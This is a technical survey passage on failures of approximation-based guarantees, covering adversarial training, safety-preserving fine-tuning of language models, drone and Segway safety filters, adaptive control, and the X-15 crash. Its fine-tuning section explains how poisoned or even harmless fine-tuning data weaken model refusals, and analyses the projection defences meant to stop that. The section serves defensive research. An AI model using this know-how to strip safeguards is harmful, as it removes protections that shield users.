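Catastrophic overfitting remains a central obstacle to fast adversarial training, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). *SORA* (2026) groups the many remedies into categories, including random noise and attack steps that adapt during training. In the latest account, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the model's weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

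Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back towards the robust average. This fits the earlier finding about linearity, since a single-step attack that no longer works cannot reveal the lost robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes another cause, that the network overfits to the attack pattern as if it were a backdoor trigger.

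Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images drops too far. A stronger single-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. With the reset, its final accuracy was 50.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the method did slightly better than multi-step training with about half the computation. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where Pan finds that the running average eventually drifts too. It also doesn't make the linear assumption hold, because it only responds to failures found by regular tests with an attack that doesn't need that assumption.

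In both groups of experiments, training drives the network into regions where the approximation fails, but the effects on the loss are opposite. At the edge of stability, too much curvature makes the weights oscillate, which causes spikes in the training loss and pushes the weights towards flatter regions. In single-step adversarial training, curvature causes the attack to miss the worst input changes. This lowers the training loss, so the network appears to improve.

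Even a multi-step check can mislead if it is weak. After the collapse, Pan's network scored 86% against an attack with three small steps. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack gave a better warning. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, a period that Pan's once-per-epoch measurements missed.

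## Fine-tuning experiments on the safeguards of language models

Chat models learn late in training to refuse harmful requests, and developers then often fine-tune them on another task, such as summarizing text or solving math problems. This can weaken the refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful. As in single-step adversarial training, the loss does not show the damage, because it measures only performance on the new task.

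### Updates that should leave refusals alone

The usual argument for safe fine-tuning relies on a linearization. Let S be a loss that grows as the model's answers to harmful requests become less safe, and let Δ be an update to the weights. To first order, S changes by ∇S·Δ, so an update perpendicular to ∇S leaves safety unchanged. A defence can therefore find the directions that affect refusals and remove the part of each update that lies along them.

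Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, apply this idea inside the network. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. Their method, GuardSpace, records the inputs that each layer receives when the model reads a set of harmful prompts, and builds a matrix P that projects onto the null space, the directions at right angles to all those inputs. During fine-tuning the layer computes

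(W′ + BAP)x,

where W′ is frozen and B and A are the small trainable matrices of LoRA. For any recorded input, Px = 0, so the trained part contributes nothing. Each layer then passes unchanged values to the next, and the model's output stays the same however large the steps are. This defence needs neither a linear approximation nor a limit on the step size.

However, the guarantee covers only the sampled prompts and only the first token of each answer, because reading a prompt determines only that token. There may also be no exact null space, since most layers of Llama-2-7B take inputs of 4,096 numbers, and 520 prompts of ten tokens each supply 5,200 input vectors, which could span the whole space. The program would then have to treat directions with little activity as if they had none, which would make the guarantee approximate.

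Zhang and colleagues compared GuardSpace with ordinary LoRA by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks, with a tenth of the training examples harmful. They measured a harmful score, the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier flagged. The average score was 40.5% with LoRA and 2.4% with GuardSpace, the same as before fine-tuning, and task accuracy was slightly higher with GuardSpace. On the mathematics task, removing GuardSpace's projector raised the score from 3.6% to 52%. The score was 24.8% with a projector built from 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with one built from more than 220. When the mathematics data contained no harmful examples, the scores were 8.8% for LoRA and 2.8% for GuardSpace, so most of the reported gain applies to poisoned data.

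Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, recompute the projection at every step. Their method, SafeGrad, calculates the gradient u of the user's task and the gradient s of a safety loss on trusted examples. If u·s is negative, a step on the task would raise the safety loss, and the program replaces u with

u − (u·s/‖s‖²)s.

SafeGrad then adds s, which pulls the model back towards its original answers. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 for harmless data and fell to −0.16 for entirely harmful data. In tests with 5% to 25% harmful examples, the average harmful score was 49.4% without a defence and 4.0% with SafeGrad, which lowered task accuracy by about half a percentage point.

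SafeGrad's projection constrains updates less than its formula implies. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model. Both the loss and its gradient are zero at the start, so the projection leaves the first update unchanged. The program also uses AdamW, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient, and this can leave the update no longer at right angles to the safety gradient. For example, (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1), but (1, −0.5) is not. The scores are good evidence that the method as a whole works, but not that its updates leave safety unchanged to first order.

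### The Fisher information matrix and the quartic law

Because that gradient vanishes at the original model, the first-order argument cannot tell harmful updates from harmless ones there. What counts is the quadratic approximation that TRPO and CPO also use to measure their steps:

S(θ* + Δ) ≈ ½Δ·FΔ,

where θ* stands for the original weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log p multiplied by its own transpose, where p is the probability of an answer drawn from the model. An eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue is a direction in which a small move changes the answers a lot.

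Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that avoiding such directions at the start is not enough. Let M be the space spanned by the d most sensitive directions, P the projection onto it, and g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, whose Hessian is ∇g. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the others add up to at most ε.
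2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient barely touches M: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The path bends towards M: ‖F^(1/2)P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ.

The theorem follows gradient flow for a short time t. Taylor's formula gives

θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + ½t²(∇g)g + terms of order t³.

The second condition makes the part of −t·g inside M small, but the bend is not small. The drift into M, weighted by sensitivity, is therefore at least ½γt² − εt, minus terms of order t³. Since S grows with the square of the drift, Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety grows at least like t⁴. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the loss of safety by 16.

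The lower bound on the drift is positive only after t = 2ε/γ, which must fall within the short interval on which the expansion holds. The theorem does not give the length of that interval. A more careful version of the bound in the appendix multiplies ε by the square root of F's largest eigenvalue. For plain gradient descent, t is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate, so 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 give t = 0.0025. The simpler bound would be positive by the end of such a run only if γ were more than 800 times ε.

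### A path that bends, in two parameters

Take a model with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and the fine-tuning loss −x − xy. Its gradient is (−1 − y, −x), which is (−1, 0) at the start. Suppose the safety loss is ½y², so that y is the only sensitive direction. The first gradient is exactly at right angles to it, but under gradient flow

dx/dt = 1 + y, dy/dt = x.

As x grows, it makes y increase. The solution is x = sinh t and y = cosh t − 1. For small t, y is about ½t², so the safety loss is about t⁴/8. Doubling t therefore multiplies the loss by about 16, from 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 to 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

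This drift is not a discretization error. One gradient descent step goes from (0, 0) to (η, 0), which leaves y unchanged at any step size η. y first changes on the second step, because the gradient has changed direction by then.

A different safety loss on the same path breaks the law. Let the model's answer be a number that is normally distributed around

m = y + 1 − √(1 + x²)

with variance 1. The KL divergence from the original answer is then ½m². At the starting point F is the same as before, and all three conditions hold with ε = 0 and γ = 1. But gradient flow keeps (1 + y)² − x² equal to 1, so m stays at zero and safety never changes. The t⁴ law therefore does not follow from the three conditions alone. The proof subtracts a remainder of order t³ and then ignores it, although t³ is larger than t⁴ when t is small. An appendix adds the condition that γ must exceed a constant for how fast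 the sensitive directions turn. With that constant calculated as in the appendix's proof, the example is excluded.

The table shows how a projection can affect each of the two safety losses when x reaches 1. The recomputed projection makes ten moves, each of which follows the current insensitive direction and raises x by 0.1.

| Method | Safety loss ½y² | Safety loss ½m² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, no projection | 0.086 | 0 |
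| Projection fixed at the start | 0 | 0.086 |
| Projection recomputed before each move | 0 | 0.0006 |

A fixed projection keeps y at zero at any step size, so the bend in the third condition cannot carry the path into M. The fixed projection fails in the right-hand column because the sensitive direction turns as x grows. Recomputing the projection removes most of that error, and the rest comes from taking finite steps along a tangent. With steps of 0.01, the remaining error falls to about 0.000006.

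Springer and colleagues write that curvature makes projections fail unless they are continually updated during training, and they give GuardSpace as an example of a projection method. Their theorem does not prove this claim, because it describes fine-tuning without projection. A fixed projection can still fail when the sensitive directions change, but GuardSpace's equation holds for its sampled prompts however far the weights move.

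### Harmfulness scores on two small models

Springer and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on seven datasets, both with LoRA and with all weights trainable, and prompted it with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | LLaMA, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
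|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca (instructions), 100 random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 100 random | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
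| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning Qwen on mathematics problems moved its score most of the way to the score it reached with openly harmful data. The same problems hardly affected LLaMA, and two of its LoRA runs ended at 1.10, no worse than before fine-tuning. Neither the data nor the fine-tuning method alone determines the outcome.

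To connect these scores with the geometry, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, D·FD, where D is the total change in a block of weights. Half of this score is the second-order estimate of the lost safety. They estimated F from 100 safe answers after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues of F fell off steeply, which they present as support for the first condition. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of that low rank comes from the sample size.

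With all weights trainable, the overlap score separated bad advice and openly harmful data from the harmless tasks. It did not clearly separate the 100 selected Alpaca examples, which other researchers had chosen because they tend to weaken refusals. This exception is important because the Alpaca examples are ordinary instructions, the kind of data whose damage the theory was meant to explain. The score also did not fully match the results on Qwen, where the mathematics problems had low overlap but still led to a harmfulness score of 3.42.

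With LoRA, overlap was not clearly related to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, so the original F is a poor guide, and that its updates may need a second-order analysis. The overlap score is also calculated from the weight changes, so a developer has to fine-tune the model first.

None of these experiments measured the t⁴ law. They compared models before and after fine-tuning, and Springer and colleagues did not calculate γ, a calculation they describe as computationally prohibitive. A direct test would save the weights at each early step, compute the KL divergence on harmful prompts, and plot it against time on logarithmic axes. The law predicts a slope of about 4, whereas a first gradient that already overlaps with M would give a slope of about 2.

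### A geometry that changes during fine-tuning

The quartic law treats F as nearly constant along the path. Guo, Chen and colleagues measured how F changes in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They started from instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models, gave some of them extra training in refusing harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. For each block of weights, they tracked the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix.

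The extra refusal training lowered this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for fine-tuning on a science quiz. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns recognition into refusal.

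The hundredfold drop may be weak evidence about geometry. The estimate uses fixed refusals instead of answers sampled from the model, so it shrinks whenever the model fits those refusals well. Suppose a single weight sets the probability of refusing, p, through the logistic function. The squared gradient of log p is (1 − p)², which falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The true Fisher information, p(1 − p), falls only about ninefold. The later rise could likewise reflect the model becoming less likely to refuse. This effect does not by itself explain why the rise occurred in the last layers while the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the changes is the more informative finding.

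The behaviour changed drastically. The table shows the share of harmful requests that a Llama model answered unsafely.

| Model before fine-tuning | At the start | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| With 256 refusal examples | 0% | 85.7% |
| With about 10,000 refusal examples | 0% | 59.6% |

If refusal training had really made the model a hundred times flatter, the second-order formula would predict about a hundredth of the damage from the same update. The drop from 75.4% to 59.6% is nowhere near a hundredfold. Either the measured flatness is misleading or the updates were too large for the formula to be accurate.

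There is some evidence that the updates were long. In the Llama model with 256 refusal examples, accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%, so the damage was not confined to safety. The corresponding Qwen model is a clearer case of damage specific to safety, since its MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points while unsafe answers rose from 0% to 72.4%.

Guo and colleagues also tested a first-order remedy, fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In the model with 256 refusal examples, this reduced unsafe answers from 83.0% for random data to 54.2%. Gradient conflict evidently contributes to the damage, but removing most of the conflict did not eliminate the damage. LoRA helped more at first. In the model with about 10,000 refusal examples, it limited unsafe answers to 11.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but the rate reached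 31.2% after 5,000.

Experiments that copy internal activations from one model to another provide some of the evidence that the model still recognizes harmful requests. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing, but this result is nearly guaranteed because only the conversion into token probabilities comes after that layer. The smaller recovery from copying earlier layers is more informative. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0%. In the model with the most refusal training, starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, which would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased the underlying knowledge.

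### Is there a fixed subspace to protect?

Projection works best if safety occupies directions that other abilities do not need. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights, fine-tuned the models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples, and removed those directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but accuracy in mathematics also fell, and faster than when they removed random directions. Updates along the main directions had large effects, both useful and harmful.

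This is strong evidence against that way of choosing a safety subspace. It is weaker evidence against GuardSpace, which derives its projector from activations on harmful prompts and applies it throughout training, so that the remaining weights can adapt to the restriction. Task accuracy did not suffer in the GuardSpace experiments, even though Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions, which should make restricting updates to a null space reduce accuracy on the new task.

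Several defences still measure the model's safety geometry only once. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes its projection matrix from the original model and applies it to every update. Its null space includes directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues, so updates may still slightly change the model's outputs on harmful prompts. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which concerns guard models that classify text as harmful or harmless, also computes its safety subspace once and holds it fixed.

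There is some evidence that a fixed geometry can be adequate. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the loss surface of Llama-3 8B Instruct before and after fine-tuning, and measured a change of 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. But the comparison used two-dimensional slices, which can miss a sharp change in a few directions, such as the one Guo and colleagues report in the last layer.

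*SPARD* (2026) checks safety afresh during training. After each step on the user's task, its algorithm measures the safety loss ℓ on a new batch of trusted examples. If ℓ exceeds a threshold τ, the program moves the weights against the safety gradient s by

the smaller of (ℓ − τ)/‖s‖² and a fixed limit, times s.

Without the limit, this is the shortest move that would bring a linear prediction of the loss down to the threshold, much like the correction in CSPO. If the loss is convex, the true loss is at or above the linear prediction, so a single correction generally leaves it above the threshold. For the loss ½z² at z = 1 with a threshold of 0.1, the correction moves z to 0.6, where the loss is still 0.18. Repeated corrections bring the loss closer to the threshold, but the next step on the user's task may raise it again.

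The published scores cannot show whether recomputing the projection is worth the extra computation, because SafeGrad's 4.0% and GuardSpace's 2.4% come from different models, training data and classifiers. A fair comparison would fine-tune one model on the same data with one type of projection, and vary only how often the projection is recomputed.

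## Robots and aircraft: evidence from physical systems

Trials on hardware show whether the time between updates still matters among delays, sensor noise and motors that don't quite deliver the commanded thrust.

### Quadrotors that must stay above the floor

In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...* (2024), Brunke, Zhou and colleagues tested filters that had to keep a sinking drone off the floor. The drone was a 33-gram Crazyflie 2.1, and a separate controller kept it level so that it moved only up and down. The safe set was an ellipse in height and vertical speed, which allowed heights from 0.25 to 2 metres when the drone was at rest. An unsafe policy set the thrust 5% below the drone's weight, so it sank slowly from a hover at about 1.25 metres.

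With this safe set, a filter based on a single barrier is inactive whenever the vertical speed is zero. The researchers compared it with three repairs:

| Filter | Range of the chattering thrust, relative to hover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | No chattering | Left the safe set |
| Standard, one barrier | −14% to +37% of weight | Left the safe set |
| Penalty that favours hovering when the filter is nearly inactive | −0.16% to +2% | Stayed inside |
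| Safe set rotated by 30 degrees | No chattering | Stayed inside the rotated set |
| Five straight-line barriers | No chattering | Briefly left the new, smaller set but stayed inside the original |

The last two repairs change the definition of safety. The rotated ellipse extends beyond the original one, so some states that were unsafe under the old definition count as safe under the new one. The five straight lines exclude a large part of the original set. The researchers suggest that the brief violations may have been caused by a mismatch between the drone and their linear model or by the long sampling period, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

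The paper gives a sampling period of 0.167 seconds, or six updates a second. At that rate, the strongest thrust in the table would change the drone's speed by 0.6 metres per second in one period, although the safe set allows at most 0.5. The sampling period may be a misprint for 0.0167 seconds, which matches the later trial's 60 updates a second.

In that later trial, published in 2026, Brunke and colleagues let a quadrotor pitch as well as climb while a tracking controller tried to follow an unsafe path. At 60 updates a second, the drone oscillated and left the safe set with one barrier but did neither with two. According to the equations, the two-barrier design stays active because its barriers stop constraining the thrust only at vertical speeds of 2.5 metres per second up or down, and the overlap of the two sets allows no more than about 0.66 metres per second.

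Slow updating alone does not explain the failure. Both filters used α(h) = 3h, and 3 divided by 60 is 0.05, far below the limit of 1 that kept the sampled cart behind its wall. The paper reports no tightening of the barriers for this flight, so the two-barrier result is evidence for the design rather than for the sampled-data theorem.

Neither paper gives the number of flights or the size of the violation under the standard filter. The size would help to identify the cause. The value of h is 1 at the centre of the 2026 safe set. From rest at the set's lower edge, one sampling period of downward acceleration at 1 metre per second squared lowers h by about 0.0008, and one period of free fall lowers it by about 0.06. A violation much larger than 0.06 must have built up over several periods or come partly from delays and modelling errors.

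The plots show one flight per filter. If both filters in the 2026 trial had a 50% chance of leaving the safe set, one flight each would produce the published pattern a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the theory predicted both the chattering and the states where it would start, and the chattering occurred in two different experiments. The trials show that a filter designed in continuous time can fail on a real drone at an ordinary update rate, but not how often it does.

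### A Segway and a margin chosen by trial

In *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021), Schilliger, Lew and colleagues aimed to guarantee safety between updates on a two-wheeled mini-Segway. The robot had to move to a new position while keeping its pitch angle within a limit beyond which it could fall over. Its controllers used model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first input and replans.

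On a small on-board computer, planning further ahead means updating less often. The researchers compared a full optimization with a version that needs less computation because it solves only one linear-quadratic approximation per update. Each planned step covers 0.07 seconds.

| Controller | Planned steps | Updates per second | Move of 0.4 m | Move of 0.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimization | 15 | 33 | Unsafe | Not shown |
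| Approximation | 50 | 33 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Approximation with a barrier condition | 15 | 100 | Not shown | Unsafe |
| Approximation with Tube-CBF | 15 | 100 | Not shown | Safe |

With the ordinary barrier condition, the optimization had no solution shortly after the 0.7-metre move began. Tube-CBF applies the same condition to an idealized path inside a smaller safe set. A second controller pulls the robot towards that path. If it always keeps the robot within a known distance of the path, called the "tube", the robot provably stays in the original safe set.

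The hardware did not meet the conditions of that proof. Calculating the tube rigorously required Lipschitz constants so large that the result was too conservative to use. Schilliger and colleagues instead reserved a third of the motor voltage, 1.8 of 5.4 volts, for the second controller. They call this margin "not exact", but it worked well in practice. They also approximated the barrier with a polynomial fitted to about a million grid points, and the polynomial can be wrong between those points. A more direct method, with a Lipschitz margin at every update, left no usable safe region on the real robot. It worked only in simulation, on a slower Segway with frequent updates.

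Comparing the last two rows is still informative, because both controllers ran at the same rate and planned equally far ahead. But Tube-CBF added a smaller safe set and a second feedback controller at once, and both would also help against modelling errors. A trial with the same voltage reserve but no second controller would show how much of the improvement came from correcting for discretization. As with the drones, the paper plots single runs and gives no failure rate.

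### The MIT rule

Adaptive control has a longer record of conflict between proofs and the behavior of real machines. An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, so it counts as a learning system here. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) begins its timeline of the field with the MIT rule, which H. P. Whitaker and colleagues developed in the 1950s.

The rule compares the machine's output with that of a reference model that behaves as the designer wants. If e is the difference and θ an adjustable parameter, the rule moves θ down the slope of ½e²:

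dθ/dt = −γ·e·(∂e/∂θ).

The adaptation gain γ acts as a learning rate. The slope ∂e/∂θ describes how the error would respond if θ were constant. But θ is changing, and the machine takes time to react, so the slope is accurate only if γ is small enough that θ changes slowly compared with the machine's response.

A simple machine shows how small. Let its output y obey

y″ + y′ + y = θr,

where r is a constant command and the correct θ is 1. Once the reference model has settled at r, the slope is also r, so the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γre. Subtracting the model's equation from the machine's and differentiating once gives

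e‴ + e″ + e′ + γr²e = 0,

and the error dies out exactly when γr² is below 1. The limit on the gain depends on the command. At γ = 0.1, a command of 2 is safe, but a command of 4 produces an oscillation that doubles about every six seconds. An engineer who tested only gentle commands would see no sign of trouble. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, includes "the unpredictable failure of the MIT rule" among the problems that the field had to explain before engineers could trust it.

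Later designers chose update rules for which they could construct a Lyapunov function. Suppose the machine reacts faster, with y′ + y = θr. With the same update, dθ/dt = −γre, the Lyapunov function e² + (θ − 1)²/γ changes at the rate −2e², which is never positive, so the controller is stable for every gain and every command. The only difference from the previous example is the machine's relative degree, which is one here and two there. A proof that allows any adaptation gain therefore depends on knowing the relative degree, which a small delay in a motor or sensor can change.

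### Rohrs's counterexample

By 1980, several groups had proofs of this kind for general linear machines. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the assumption about relative degree is false. They simulated a controller designed for a first-order machine on one that also had two fast, well-damped modes. Every physical machine has such modes, for example in its motors or flexible parts.

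The controller adjusts one number that multiplies the command and another, k, that multiplies the measured output. In the simplified model, the loop is stable for any fixed k below 0.5. With the fast modes included, it is stable only for k between −17.03 and 0.5. The simulations started with k at −0.65, well inside this range.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
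| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within about 70 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Slow drift, then unstable within about 560 seconds |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Slow drift, then unstable within about 1,120 seconds |

At 16.1 radians per second, the machine's output lags its input by half a cycle, so a correction has the wrong sign and strengthens the oscillation.

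The slow failures happen because the update multiplies the error by the measured output, and the disturbance is present in both. The product contains the square of a sine wave, which averages ½ instead of zero and pushes k steadily in one direction. The output can look settled for minutes while k drifts towards the edge of the stable range. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's amplitude, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause instability. A lower adaptation gain would also slow the drift but not stop it.

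The counterexample from Rohrs and colleagues is a poor example of a step that is too long, because the proofs failed by assuming a model that didn't match the machine. Rohrs and colleagues report analogous results for discrete-time algorithms, so analysing the finite steps exactly would not have prevented the problem. Their evidence also comes from simulation, although they included fast modes and disturbances because every real machine has them.

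Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper, traced the drift to the command. A constant command carries enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. The pairs of values that fit equally well form a line, and a disturbance can push the parameters along it until the loop becomes unstable. A strong enough command at a low enough frequency would determine both parameters. Åström also suggested monitoring the command and switching adaptation off when it carries too little information. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer commands can help, but warned that even then the controller may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

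### Gain limits and robust update rules

Åström analysed the counterexample using averaging theory, which replaces the rapidly varying update with its average over time. For the MIT rule with a single gain and a sinusoidal command, the average correction is proportional to cos φ, where φ is the angle by which the real output lags behind the model's. Slow adaptation settles when φ is below 90 degrees, but above 90 degrees the parameter diverges no matter how small the adaptation gain is.

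The two fast modes in Rohrs's machine add a lag of 55 degrees at 8 radians per second and 94 degrees at 16.1. Averaging therefore predicts that this simpler controller will succeed at the first frequency and fail at the second, the same pattern as in the first two rows of the table.

The average is reliable only if adaptation is slow, so a usable theorem must also limit the gain. In the example with the constant command, the averaged equation is dθ/dt = −γr²(θ − 1), which converges for every γ. The exact analysis shows that convergence requires γr² < 1. A common remedy is normalization, which divides the gain by 1 + r². The condition then holds for every command if γ is at most 1, but adaptation is slower when the command is large.

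Other changes to the update rule are meant to stop the drift:

- **Dead zone.** The controller stops adapting while the error is smaller than the disturbance could cause. The designer needs a bound on the disturbance and must accept an error of about that size.
- **Leakage.** An extra term, −σθ, pulls the parameter back towards zero. A steady push p then moves it no further than about p/σ, but the pull also biases the parameter when there is no disturbance.
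- **Projection.** The controller keeps each parameter inside a preset range. In Rohrs's example, a range of −10 to 0 for k would exclude every value at which the fixed loop is unstable.

The designer must know something about the modes that the first-order model omits to choose the range for projection, because the model gives no lower limit for k. The range alone does not prove stability, since a loop that is stable at each fixed k can become unstable while k is changing. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives a proof for linear machines whose states are all measurable. It uses a smoothed form of projection that makes the controller robust to unmodelled dynamics, whatever state the machine starts in.

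Each of these methods restored the guarantee with a stated drawback, either slower adaptation, a remaining error or a need for extra knowledge about the machine. Anderson and Dehghani conclude in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control* that engineers now understand the difficulties with the MIT rule, Rohrs's counterexample and bursting, and have ways to mitigate them. In bursting, a controller that has run quietly for a long time suddenly oscillates because its parameters have drifted.

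### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only the third of the three aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. On 15 November 1967, X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this is the only flight accident that has killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

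The MH-96 used a threshold rule, not a gradient rule, to adjust the feedback gain, which sets how strongly the controls respond to an error. It was designed to keep the gain as high as possible. A circuit measured oscillations in the controller's output at frequencies where instability was likely. The gain fell when these oscillations exceeded a threshold and rose otherwise. This method deliberately kept the aircraft close to instability, but it worked well for years, and pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two X-15s.

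NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) lists the system's benefits but records divergent motions in flight when the gain was above its critical value and the controls had reached their limits.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, set out the sequence of the accident:

1. At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, and the pilot switched to backup systems.
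2. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive, and the aircraft's heading began to drift.
3. At the peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the nose pointed 15 degrees to the right of the flight path. The drift then continued until the aircraft was flying sideways.
4. The aircraft entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot recovered at 118,000 feet, but into an inverted dive.
5. The MH-96 began a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

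They then simulated the aircraft and a reconstruction of the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused at about 15 degrees, left its course near the peak and entered a spin, and the adaptive gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, both of which depended on the pilot.

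Dydek and colleagues conclude that the sudden change in the controls took the aircraft outside the conditions the MH-96 was designed for, and that the MH-96's gain adjustments were inadequate. They do not claim that the MH-96 adapted too fast. The simulation shows that such a failure could have led to the crash, but the 80% loss is an assumption, and other combinations of faults might produce a similar path.

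NASA's later reviews give more weight to other causes. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) describe failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. They also blame oversights in the cockpit interface design. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr add missing environmental tests as an underlying cause, and place the start of the controller's oscillation after the spin. The oscillation therefore cannot explain the initial loss of control, though it may explain why the aircraft didn't recover.

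The accident board's recommendations also addressed other causes. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board asked for a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of future pilots for vertigo, which Adams may have played down.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a replacement controller that accounts for lost control effectiveness and the limits of the control surfaces. In the simulation where the MH-96 failed, the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) gives a fuller analysis and describes a controller of this type based on a Lyapunov function.

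The conference paper calls its design "provably correct" and infers that every X-15 flight would have been safe with it. This inference goes well beyond the evidence, because the researchers tested the design on the kind of fault it was built to handle, and the design relies on flight equations linearized around a series of steady flight conditions, all far from a Mach 5 spin.

The flight record is not enough to determine how much the adaptive controller added to the risk. X-15-3 crashed on its 65th flight, and the three aircraft made about 200 flights in total. If every flight had carried the same risk, there would still have been about a one in three chance that a single fatal accident would involve X-15-3.

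## How papers report the gap between the proof and the system

Dydek and colleagues called their X-15 controller "provably correct" and described the linearization behind the proof in the same paper, but a reader who remembers only that phrase will overrate the guarantee. It therefore matters where a paper states its limits and how plainly. Four works from earlier sections all state their limits, but they differ widely in placement and clarity.

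| Work | Strongest wording | What limits it | Where the limit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training" | The update that runs only approximates the one with that guarantee | Method section and discussion |
| Trust region masking | "first non-vacuous" guarantee | The error bound is 4.1 and the reward is at most 1 | A table and a worked example |
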